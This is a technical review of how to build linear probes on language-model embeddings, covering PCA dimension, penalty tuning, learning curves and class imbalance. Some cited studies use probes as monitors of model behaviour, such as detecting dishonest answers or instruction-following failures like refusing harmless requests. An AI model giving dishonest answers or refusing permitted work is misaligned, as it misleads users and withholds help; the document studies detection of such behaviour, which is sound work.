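With 100 labelled people, PCA does better than the full embeddings on five of the seven outcomes when it uses all the texts. When it uses only 500 people's texts, it does better on three, worse on three and equally well on one. With 500 labelled people, the full embeddings do better on the same five outcomes whether PCA uses all the texts or only 500 people's.

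The differences are small. The largest gain is 0.035 and the largest loss is 0.031. By comparison, labelling 500 people instead of 100 raises the openness score on the full embeddings by 0.169.

This comparison may understate what PCA can do, because 128 isn't the best k for every outcome. For personality at n = 100, 16 components were enough to reach the interval of the best score. In the team's plots for age, personality and social adjustment with up to 1,000 people, 64 components usually beat the full embedding. Tuning k separately for each outcome would probably give a somewhat larger gain than the table shows, but choosing k on the test set would exaggerate that gain.

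### More precise experiments give a larger k

First k to peak depends on how many components the outcome needs and on how precisely the experiment measured the scores. Suppose the mean scores are 0.430 at k = 32, 0.442 at k = 64 and 0.450 at k = 128, which is the best k. The table shows first k to peak for different experiments with these same means.

| Training sets | Standard deviation | Interval | Lowest score inside it | First k to peak |
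|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.96 standard errors | 0.431 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.96 standard errors | 0.444 | 128 |
| 10 | 0.03 | Student's t | 0.429 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.96 standard errors | 0.444 | 128 |

With ten training sets, the standard error is 0.03/√10 = 0.0095, so the interval extends down to 0.431 and includes the score at k = 64. With a hundred, the standard error is 0.003, so the interval extends down only to 0.444 and includes only k = 128. Using ten times as many training sets therefore doubles first k to peak from 64 to 128, although the outcome, embeddings and probe are the same. With enough training sets, first k to peak always equals the k with the highest mean, even if its advantage is too small to matter.

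The type of interval also matters. For ten scores, a statistician would normally use Student's t distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26 to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. This widens the interval enough to include k = 32. The paper doesn't state which type it used.

The last row is the most worrying for the published table. Scores from different training sets usually vary less as n grows, because larger samples resemble each other more, so the interval narrows. First k to peak can then rise with n even if the curve of score against k keeps the same shape. In a caption to their plots for large samples, Ganesan and colleagues attribute the rise partly to smaller standard errors and partly to better scores for the full embedding.

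The median in the table can be much larger than the number of dimensions needed to score nearly as well as the full embeddings, as it is for the demographic outcomes. At n = 500 their median is 768, so for at least two of the three outcomes, every reduced version fell outside the interval. But reducing the embeddings to 128 components, a sixth of the full number, lowered the score by only 0.008 for age, 0.009 for gender on Facebook and 0.003 for gender in the essays.

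### Why noisy outcomes favour fewer components

The difference between demographics and the other outcomes is still too large for precision alone to explain. One likely reason is that age and gender are easier to predict. At n = 500, the full-embedding probe accounts for about 54% of the variance in age and, after undoing the correction for measurement noise, about 6% of the variance in extraversion. When an outcome is mostly noise, each additional component adds more noise relative to signal.

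Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked this out mathematically. In their model, PCA learns its components from one set of unlabelled examples, and an unpenalised regression then uses k of them on n separate labelled examples. One direction has extra variance and all the others have equal variance. The best k depends on both sample sizes:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, PCA can't find the strong direction, so it is best to keep nearly everything.
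- With many unlabelled but few labelled examples, a small k is best.
- With many labelled examples, the regression can estimate nearly all the weights, so there is again little reason to drop any.

The case with many unlabelled and few labelled texts is the usual one for someone building a probe.

How many labelled texts count as "many" depends on the noise. Suppose there are unlimited unlabelled texts and n is above d. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the outcome, and let a be the outcome variance that the ordinary directions account for together. Each of these directions then carries about a/d of signal. Once a regression already uses nearly all d directions, estimating one more weight adds about σ²/(n − d) to the error. The last direction is worth keeping if a/d is larger than this, or equivalently if

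n > d(1 + σ²/a).

With 4,096 dimensions, this requires 5,120 labelled texts if the signal in the ordinary directions is four times the noise, 8,192 if the signal equals the noise, and 20,480 if the signal is a quarter of the noise. Real embeddings have many directions with very little variance, and these often carry less signal than the average. When they do, the sample must be even larger for every direction to be worth keeping.

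The formula applies to regression without a penalty. When Njaradi and colleagues added a ridge penalty, dimension reduction helped for fewer combinations of sample sizes, and for fewer still when the penalty was stronger. This is expected because ridge already shrinks the weak directions. A sweep over k with no penalty, or one that is too weak, will therefore make PCA look more useful than it is.

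They also tested the idea on Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions and published checkpoints from different stages of training. They trained probes to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, using between 100 and 67,349 labelled sentences. With a few thousand, an intermediate k gave the best accuracy, especially for checkpoints from late in training. With all 67,349, accuracy kept rising with k. With only 100, the best k varied a lot from run to run.

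The paper reports that PCA with a tuned k matched or beat the full embedding at every sample size, but its method of choosing k favored this result. For each run, the researchers picked the k with the best validation accuracy and reported that same accuracy. Keeping all the components was one of the options, so the tuned score couldn't fall below the full embedding's, and chance alone would usually put it slightly above.

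To compare tasks, Njaradi and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine standard language-understanding datasets. They then replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones and left the validation labels unchanged. The table gives the average best k for Pythia-70M, with components learned from the task's own texts.

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Original labels | 80% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
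| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 364 | 227 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 321 | 145 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 308 | 159 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 273 | 106 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 17 | 10 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 221 | 82 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 42 | 19 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 113 | 104 |
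| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 8 | 35 |

Random labels lowered the best k on eight of the nine datasets, and the overall average fell from 185 to 99. The average for Pythia-410M fell from 321 to 147. The best k rose only on WNLI, which has just 634 training examples, and the researchers attribute the rise to chance. The drop on the other datasets supports the explanation for the personality and mental-health outcomes, where the labels are also noisy.

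The rows run from the largest dataset to the smallest, and each average covers several sample sizes, so the larger datasets have an advantage. Size doesn't explain all the differences, because CoLA has more training examples than STS-B but an average best k of only 17, compared with 221 for STS-B. A model with 70 million parameters may barely represent grammaticality, in which case extra components would add little but noise. A k that works well for one kind of label can evidently be far off for another, even with the same model.

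### Sweeps on models with larger embeddings

The Pythia models and RoBERTa are small by current standards. Buckmann and Hill varied the number of components for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They converted every task with three or four classes into a two-class task by grouping all but the most common class together. A few components were enough for small training samples, but with larger samples, accuracy often peaked at 30 to 50 components.

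This is about 1% of the embedding. Ganesan and colleagues reported that most outcomes needed about a twelfth of the dimensions, or 64 of 768. A twelfth of 4,096 would be 341, well above Buckmann and Hill's peak. The number of components therefore seems to carry over to larger embeddings better than the fraction does. The tasks also differ, and the question in the Llama prompts probably lowers the best k, since it concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

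Yao and colleagues used 64 components for most of their probes on rhetorical questions. Using the full embedding instead changed AUROC by less than one point in every layer, but they tested this only on a probe whose weights are the difference between the two class means. Dropping weak components is bound to have little effect on such a probe.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and their means differ by δ along a component with variance v. The gap between the means contributes δ²/4 to that variance, so δ² can't exceed 4v. Since the probe uses δ as its weight, the component adds δ²v, or at most 4v², to the variance of the probe's scores. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, the most it can add is ten thousand times smaller. Removing low-variance components therefore changes the scores little.

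A logistic probe can give a low-variance component a large weight, either because the component helps predict the label or because the probe is fitting noise. The check therefore doesn't show that 64 components are enough for the logistic probes in the same study. Yao and colleagues argue that 64 are enough because the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less, but a component's variance is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts the label.

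*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 16 components of Qwen3-1.7B's 2,048-dimensional hidden states in a probe that predicts whether the model will refuse a question or give a wrong answer. On 549 questions, the probe did 7.4 percentage points better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. Sixteen components can therefore hold a useful signal, but this comparison doesn't show whether the probe would do better with more.

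### Whether the original number of dimensions matters

One might expect a 4,096-dimensional embedding to need more labelled texts than a 768-dimensional one simply because it is longer. For a penalised linear probe, this isn't so. The ridge prediction for a new text x is

x·w = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

leaving out the intercept. The embeddings enter this formula only through inner products between texts, the entries of XXᵀ and of Xx. The number d doesn't appear. If we appended 4,096 columns of zeros to the table, every inner product would stay the same and so would every prediction. The same holds for a logistic probe with a squared penalty.

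How the variance is spread over the directions affects how easily a probe can learn from an embedding. An embedding with 4,096 columns and most of its variance in 50 directions can be easier to learn from than one with 768 columns and an even spread. Among other drawbacks, a large d takes more memory and requires more texts for PCA to find its components.

In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) trained logistic probes to sort bank customers' questions into 77 classes, using five labelled examples per class and a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The table compares test accuracy across models for these probes and for a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each text to the class whose mean embedding is closest.

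| Embedding model | Dimensions | Logistic probe | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.797 | 0.768 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.854 | 0.846 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.720 | 0.602 |
| E5-Mistral after PCA | 1,024 | 0.719 | 0.633 |

E5-Mistral, the model with the longest embeddings, did worst. When Qu reduced its embeddings to 1,024 dimensions, the same number as BGE-large's, the probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the gap between the two models comes from other differences between them, not from embedding length. E5-Mistral also differs from the other two models in design, since it is built on a model that processes text from left to right. Qu looked for a model with more than 1,024 dimensions that processes text in both directions and found none, so comparing off-the-shelf models can't separate the effects of design and length.

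The experiment doesn't show that PCA is useless here, because a test with 30 or 100 components could have given a different result. With 385 labelled texts, 1,024 dimensions are still far more than the sample can span. The leading 1,024 components should also keep nearly all the variance, and with it nearly all of each inner product, so a penalised probe should have changed little. The nearest-centroid classifier gained three points from the same projection, so results for one kind of classifier need not hold for another.

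### Choosing k by validation

The best k depends on the label, the model and the penalty, so trying several values on the data at hand is better than relying on a published table. For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted logistic regressions on ten different numbers of components, kept the number with the highest validation AUROC, and scored that probe on a separate test set. Every test set had at least 100 examples, and the average was 1,945.

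They used no penalty on the components, so k was the only protection against overfitting. It is usually better to choose k and λ together:

1. Set the test data aside before anything else, with all texts by one person on the same side of the split.
2. List the candidate values of k, for example 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and include the full embedding. If PCA has only the labelled texts to learn from, the size of the training folds limits k. With 100 labelled texts and five folds, the largest possible k is 79.
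3. For each k, try a wide range of λ, and leave the components unscaled so that the penalty still favours the strong ones.
4. Score every combination by cross-validation on the same folds, and relearn the components inside each fold unless they come from separate texts. Repeat with several random divisions into folds and average the results.
5. For each k, take the score at its best λ. Then choose the smallest k whose score is within a fixed margin of the highest, such as 0.01.
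6. Refit the probe on all the training data with the chosen settings, and score it once on the test data.

Researchers should choose the margin in step 5 in advance, based on how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller probe. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.430, 0.442 and 0.450, a margin of 0.01 selects k = 64. A fixed margin, unlike a confidence interval, doesn't select a larger k just because someone ran more training sets. If probe size doesn't matter, the margin can be zero.

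With a small sample, this procedure can only rule out bad values of k. Suppose probes with two different values of k have the same true accuracy, but exactly one of them is right on 10 of 100 validation texts. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.10/100) = 0.032, three times the margin. Reducing it to 0.005 would take 4,000 labelled texts. Repeating the cross-validation removes some of the variation from how the texts are split into folds, but not the error from having only 100 texts.

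With 100 labelled texts, a search over k is unlikely to find the best value. The small differences in performance between PCA and the full RoBERTa embeddings suggest that missing the best value rarely matters much.

 

A full embedding with a well-tuned λ is a sensible default at this sample size. If the probe has to be small, fixing k in advance at about 30 to 60 is consistent with most of the results for noisy labels and for Llama 2.

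Tuning λ is a better use of computing time than tuning k. In Qu's experiments, leaving scikit-learn's C at its default of 1 lowered the probe's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points in every setting. That drop is as large as the largest difference between PCA and the full embeddings in the RoBERTa results, and several times the typical difference. A researcher who later labels many more texts should search over both k and λ again, because a k that suited 100 texts may leave out components that could help a probe trained on 5,000.

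## How many labelled training examples a probe needs

Labelling more texts often improves a probe more than any choice of penalty or number of dimensions, but labelling takes time and money, and each new label usually helps less than the one before. Published estimates of how many labels are enough range from a few dozen to many thousands. They vary mostly because labels differ in how directly the language model represents them, how many kinds of text they cover and, though this is less clear, how many classes they have.

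### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's score on held-out texts against n. To draw one, a researcher sets aside one test set for all sizes and picks several training sizes, each a fixed multiple of the last, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. At each size, the researcher draws several random training sets from the pool, fits a probe to each with λ chosen afresh, and averages the test scores. Several draws are needed because, at small n, the score depends heavily on which examples are drawn. An unpenalised probe can get worse as n approaches d, so a dip in the curve does not always mean that the new labels are bad.

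The scores from different draws become more alike as n grows, partly because the draws share more of their examples. Checkervarty drew training sets of 590 from sets of 600 synthetic conversations. Any two draws from the same set share at least 580 conversations, so their scores would agree closely even if a newly written set of 600 gave a different result.

Buckmann and Hill drew learning curves for 17 tasks with 50 repeated splits. The table shows mean accuracies, with some individual tasks listed below them.

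| Tasks | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Ten with two classes | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Six with three classes | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Emotions in tweets (four classes) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Spam comments (two classes) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Legal texts about work (two classes) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
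| Central bankers' policy stance (three classes) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first 90 extra labels raised mean accuracy by 0.11, and the next 300 raised it by 0.03. Accuracy differed much more between tasks. Ten examples gave an accuracy of 0.92 for legal texts about work, while 400 gave only 0.63 for central bankers' statements. An average curve like the one in the first row is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

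### Saturation point and half-gain size

Checkervarty reads two numbers from a learning curve. The saturation point is the smallest tested n after which no further step gains more than 0.01 AUROC per doubling of the data. If the score rises from A₁ at n₁ examples to A₂ at n₂, the gain per doubling is

(A₂ − A₁)/log₂(n₂/n₁).

In one of his curves for high-stakes situations, AUROC rose from 0.926 at 110 examples to 0.934 at 170. This gain of 0.008 over 0.63 doublings equals 0.013 per doubling, so the curve had not saturated at 110 examples. Later steps gained less than 0.01 per doubling, so it saturated at 170.

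This reading is sensitive to noise. Another of the high-stakes curves went from 0.919 at 80 examples to 0.911 at 110 and 0.918 at 170. Its saturation point is also 170 because the recovery from the dip at 110 counts as a gain, even though the probe did no better at 170 than at 80. With eight draws per size, the standard error of the gain from one size to the next is between 0.005 and 0.01, about as large as the threshold.

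The half-gain size comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the points:

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n₅₀/n)^g).

Here L is the score at which the curve starts, U is the score it approaches as examples are added, g sets how steeply it rises, and n₅₀, the half-gain size, is the number of examples at which the fitted score is halfway from L to U. If L is 0.5, U is 0.9, n₅₀ is 50 and g is 1, the fitted score is 0.70 with 50 examples, 0.77 with 100 and 0.86 with 450.

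Even when the half-gain size is small, a large sample can be much better than a small one. Reaching 90% of the gain takes 9^(1/g) times the half-gain size, which is 3 times for g = 2, 9 times for g = 1 and 81 times for g = 0.5. Neither number measures how good the probe is. On one set of chatbot conversations, Checkervarty's probes for harmful replies had an average AUROC of 0.72 with 80 examples and 0.74 with 590, so more data of the same sort would not have made them useful.

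The fit estimates four parameters from six or seven points, so it is often imprecise. For about a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for n₅₀ spanned more than a factor of ten. If a curve is still rising at the largest n, a lower plateau reached soon after and a higher one reached at a much larger n can fit the points equally well.

### Three concepts from 10 to 590 examples

Checkervarty used these measures to find out why some probes need more data than others. He trained probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. He tested them on 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, four for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction following. The high-stakes sets included clinical notes and logs of AI agents calling software tools. Each instruction-following set covered a different type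 of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a document the user supplied.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, 600 for each concept and prompt. A general prompt defined the concept, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, mainly using Gemma 3 27B but also three models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The probes score every token linearly and take a weighted average of the scores, so they are slightly more flexible than a linear probe on one frozen embedding.

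The next table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B with detailed prompts, averaged over the four models that generated the data. The last column shows the range of saturation points across those four models.

| Concept | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 80 | n = 170 | n = 350 | n = 590 | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
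| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 |

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. The order was similar for the smaller models, except that probes on the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, hardly learned to recognise instruction following. The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The probed model, the prompt and the model that wrote the data together explained less than 10%.

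For instruction following, the source of the training data mattered as much as the test set. With 80 examples, probes trained on conversations written by Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for those trained on conversations written by DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 590 examples, the AUROC was 0.88 for Llama's conversations and 0.93 for DeepSeek's, so a researcher who chose between the sources using 80 examples would have picked the worse one for training on 590.

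The plateaus in the table come from the synthetic data, not from a lack of information in the model. The same type of probe reached about 0.98 for all three concepts when Checkervarty trained it on real conversations from the test sources. More examples of the wrong kind can lower the score. With Llama's general-prompt conversations, the instruction probe's score fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

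The counts also leave out the separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled real conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. Someone with 80 synthetic examples and no real ones may do worse than these curves suggest.

### Separating coverage from difficulty

Instruction following might need more data because it is hard to recognise in any conversation, or because each kind of conversation is easy to learn but training on one kind helps little with the others. To separate these explanations, Checkervarty treated each test set as one kind and drew three learning curves for it, using training examples of only that kind, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind. He scored all three on test conversations of that kind, then repeated the experiment with real training conversations. The table gives the medians, with synthetic data before the slash and real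 data after it.

| | Instruction following | Harmful replies | High-stakes situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 11 / 17 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 12 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 117 / 75 | 18 / 20 | 8 / 16 |
| Mixture relative to own kind (R) | 5.3 / 4.7 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| Share of the gain without own kind | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.95 |

When the synthetic examples were all of the right kind, instruction following needed 11 to achieve half the gain, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. If instruction following were simply harder, this gap would be much larger.

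The ratio R measures how well examples of other kinds substitute for examples of the kind being tested. Suppose a mixture has six equally common kinds, and training on one doesn't improve accuracy on the others. Only one example in six then helps with a given kind, so the mixture needs six times as many examples as training on that kind alone, and R is 6. If all kinds are interchangeable, R is 1. Instruction following is close to the first case and high-stakes situations are close to the second. The number of kinds can't explain this difference by itself, because the harmful and high-stakes tests both have four kinds but differ in R.

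The half-gain size for instruction following was about ten times that of the other two concepts with synthetic mixtures, but only 1.6 times with a single kind of example. On a logarithmic scale, coverage therefore accounts for 79% of the gap. With real conversations, it accounts for 66%.

The synthetic ratios are probably somewhat too high for instruction following. The single-kind curves levelled off at a median of 0.84 and the mixture curves at 0.97, so a mixture had to reach a higher score to make half its gain. This problem doesn't affect the real conversations, where both types of curve levelled off at about 1.00, and R was still 4.7. But there were only six real instruction sets, and their ratios ranged from 1.6 to 6.8.

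The small numbers of examples for single kinds are enough for only half the gain over chance. Halfway from chance (0.50) to an AUROC of 0.84 is only 0.67, so a probe trained on 11 examples is still far from finished.

For a concept like instruction following, the training set needs enough examples of every kind the probe will meet, because 300 refusals of harmless requests barely help it with answers that contradict a document. For a concept like high-stakes situations, training on one kind of example gives the probe most of what it needs for the others. It is hard to predict which case applies. Checkervarty tested 118 properties of the test data, including how well the classes separate and how many principal components a probe needs, and none predicted the half-gain size better than the average for the concept.

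### How directly the model represents the label

Probes need fewer labelled examples when the model has already computed something close to the label. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model should call an external tool, using six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 labelled examples, and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900. The paper says the signal is easy to extract and that more data helps little beyond 450 examples. But going from 450 to 900 added between 0.010 and 0.020 to AUROC, so by Checkervarty's rule most of these curves had not saturated. For Qwen3 14B, the gap between AUROC and a perfect score fell from 0.118 with 90 examples to 0.043 with 900, which could matter a lot to someone using the probe.

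Arbitrary labels are much harder to learn. In *Before the Choice*, Gemma 4 31B read a description of a small network of states with made-up names and chose one of two actions. A probe then had to identify which of twelve candidate states the chosen action led to. The names changed from one network to the next, so no name had a fixed direction. The probe had to learn to match the model's activations before its answer with a representation of each candidate. Accuracy was 0.39 with about 218 training examples, 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852, and it reached 0.89 after the researcher added more data. Guessing would give 0.08. The probe multiplies two sets of vectors together, so it is not an ordinary linear probe, and accuracy might have changed differently with sample size if the target had been easier.

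Putting a question around each text can also reduce the number of labels needed, because it brings the embedding closer to the label. Buckmann and Hill recorded how many examples per class their probes needed to beat GPT-4's direct answers. For tweets about abortion, the probe needed 20 per class with the question and 83 without it. For legal texts about money, it needed 25 with the question and 75 without it. The probe eventually beat GPT-4 on 13 tasks with the question but only 8 without it. Spam was the one task where the probe needed fewer examples without the question, 100 instead of 125. Writing a suitable question takes a few minutes, so it is worth trying before labelling hundreds more texts.

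Results on easy datasets can understate how much data a harder version of the same task needs. Wu and Wei found that on many public safety datasets, probes were near their best score with 32 labels, often because the words alone revealed the label. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first text says that a man served in the United States Army, which is true, and the second says that he served in the United States Marine Corps, which is false. They then trained probes on 32 to one million labels.

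On these true and false statements, a probe that reads every layer and every token needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from chance to its best score with Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With the 72-billion-parameter version it needed only 240. Wu and Wei summarise this with a formula in which the half-gain size is

n₅₀ = B/√N,

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and B is a constant for each model family, task and type of probe. Making the model four times as large thus halves the number of labels needed for half the gain. The formula is only approximate. With their value of B = 3,400, it gives about 4,800 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest, well off the separately fitted values of 8,200 and 240.

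The all-layer probe has 100,352 weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,584 for a logistic probe on the last token. The last-token probe needed fewer labels to approach its best score, but that score was lower than the all-layer probe's best. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the all-layer probe overtook the last-token probe at about 9,100 labels. Most research projects have fewer labels than that, so the extra weights would have been a disadvantage.

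### More classes and noisier labels

A logistic probe for several classes learns separate weights for each class, and adding classes leaves fewer examples of each in a sample of a given size. Going from two classes to three seems to make little difference. In Buckmann and Hill's results, 79% of the gain from increasing the sample from 10 to 400 examples had come by 100 examples on two-class tasks, and 74% on three-class tasks. Tasks with dozens of classes need more labels in total, since even a few examples per class add up to hundreds. There is less evidence on whether they need more per class, because tasks with many classes usually also differ in how directly the model represents the labels.

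Noise in the labels has a clearer effect. When Ganesan and colleagues increased the sample from 100 to 500 people, the correlation they got with RoBERTa rose by about a seventh for age but nearly doubled for extraversion, whose labels are noisier.

### When one class is rare

Researchers who want to detect rare events often have a few positive examples and thousands of negatives. A simple calculation shows how much the extra negatives can help. Consider a probe that uses the difference between the two class means. If the examples in both classes vary with variance σ² along some direction, the difference between the means has a sampling variance of

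σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. A balanced sample with the same variance would have

4n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋)

examples. Five positives and five negatives count as 10, five positives and 95 negatives count as 19, and five positives and 1,750 negatives count as 20. So negatives can at most double the effective sample size, and a few dozen do most of the work. If a researcher can choose which texts to label, a balanced sample is better. A random sample of 100 texts with five positives is worth only about 19 balanced ones.

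Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers. The unbalanced training sets combined a few positives with 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers, while the balanced sets had as many negatives as positives. For the linear probes, they weighted the loss so that both classes had the same total weight. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive therefore counted 350 times as much as a negative. All the test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives.

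The table gives the improvement from the extra negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall here is the share of positives that a probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
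| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The pattern fits the calculation, because extra negatives are worth at most a doubling of the balanced sample, and a doubling helps much more at the steep start of a learning curve than near the plateau. The benefit did not clearly carry over when Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages. The extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1–10 positives but lowered it by 0.011 with 50–150, and recall fell in both cases. Both tasks may be easier than most, because the researchers kept only examples that the language model itself answered correctly.

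In another test, GPT-4o mini wrote additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the best five probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 lowered the scores, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so the probes may have learned the generator's style. But probes on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving at high multiples, while a classifier that compares texts with the class averages got much worse.

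Finally, they repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, and the difference was most noticeable with 1 to 10 positives. On text messages, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter one. These results agree with Wu and Wei's much larger experiment.

Switching to a different type of probe is not a good substitute for more labels. Kantamneni and colleagues added probes on sparse-autoencoder features to five ordinary methods, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks. This did not improve results on average, even when labels were scarce, where they had expected a benefit. It did not help with unequal classes either, across 19 class ratios from 5% to 95% positives. Choosing between methods is also difficult with so few labels. At the smallest training sizes, most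 methods had a perfect validation score, so the researchers' tie-breaking rule decided which one they used.

### Deciding from a pilot sample

Since no published number carries over safely to a new label, it is best to label a pilot sample, draw its learning curve and then decide whether to continue. The following procedure uses 200 texts:

1. List the kinds of text the probe will have to classify, and make sure the pilot includes all of them. If positives are rare, look for extra ones.
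2. Divide the pilot into five parts, with related texts in the same part. Use each part in turn as test data, and train probes on 40, 80 and 160 texts from the other four. Build each larger training set by adding texts to the smaller one, which makes the differences between sizes less noisy.
3. Repeat with at least ten random divisions, and average the gain from 40 to 80 and from 80 to 160.
4. Compare the last gain with the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of labelling. If the gain is clearly larger, label another 200 texts and repeat the procedure. Adding only 20 would change the score too little to measure.

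The last gain also gives a rough idea of how much is left. Well beyond the half-gain size, the fitted curve implies that the remaining distance to the plateau is about

(gain from the last doubling)/(2^g − 1).

If g is 1, all further labels together will add about as much accuracy as the last doubling did. If g is 0.61, the value that Wu and Wei fitted for last-token probes on Qwen 2.5, they will add about twice as much. If a probe's accuracy rose from 0.77 with 80 texts to 0.80 with 160, for example, the plateau is probably around 0.83 to 0.86. A researcher who needs 0.95 should then change the prompt, the layer or the model before labelling more texts.

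This estimate fails if the curve levels off and then rises again. On the conversations written by Llama, Checkervarty's instruction probe scored 0.836 at 110 examples, 0.837 at 170 and 0.873 at 350. Stopping at 170 would have missed a gain of 0.036. A single small gain is a weak reason to stop adding examples, especially if the texts vary a lot or the test set is small.

Checking coverage can help here. For each kind of text, train a probe on that kind alone and compute its AUROC on the other kinds. Let T be the average of these scores and K the number of kinds. Checkervarty estimates the ratio R between the half-gain sizes of the mixture and a single kind as

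R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The formula gives 1 if probes transfer perfectly, and K if they do no better than chance on other kinds. For his real instruction conversations, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so the formula gives 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. If one kind has a half-gain size of 12, a factor of 5.1 means the mixture would need about 60 examples for half the gain and, with g = 1, about 550 for 90% of it.

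The formula was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 real test sets, but for only 8 of the 13 synthetic ones. It is accurate enough to tell whether a probe needs dozens of labels or hundreds. If T is low, the next batch should contain a reasonable number of every kind of text, but the choice of texts matters less when T is high.

Switching to a larger model may be a more efficient way to improve the probe than adding labels. Wu and Wei examined 45 cases in which a researcher could reach a target score either with more labels or with the next larger model. They scored each option by multiplying the number of labels by the number of model parameters, and treated the option with the lower product as more efficient. In every case, one product was at least twice the other. Extrapolating the current model's learning curve identified the more efficient option in only 40%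 of cases, and switching to the larger model once the curve flattened was the right choice in 58%. Formulas fitted to several smaller models of the same family were right in 73%.

In one of the paper's examples, a researcher has 10,000 labels and wants to lower the error (1 − AUROC) of a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.14 to 0.13. The formulas predict that this would take 14,900 labels with the 7B model but only 7,230 with the 14B model, so the researcher could reach the target by switching models, without labelling more data.

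## Estimating probe accuracy by bootstrap resampling

When the training set is small, a probe's score depends heavily on which examples happen to be in it. To average out this variation, a researcher can use bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many training sets at random, with replacement, from a pool of labelled examples and fitting a probe to each. If the pool is much larger than each training set, the mean score is close to the true expected score. If they are about the same size, the mean is usually too low, because many of the examples drawn are repeats. Many researchers also use the spread of the scores as an error bar, which is often too narrow.

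### Ten training sets and one test set

Ganesan and colleagues used this procedure for their main results:

1. Learn the reduction once, for example PCA with k = 64, from texts outside the test set. Apply it to everyone in the pool and in the test set.
2. Draw n people from the pool at random, with replacement, so that the same person can come up more than once.
3. Fit a ridge or logistic probe to these n rows.
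4. Score the probe on the whole test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten scores, and report their mean and standard error.

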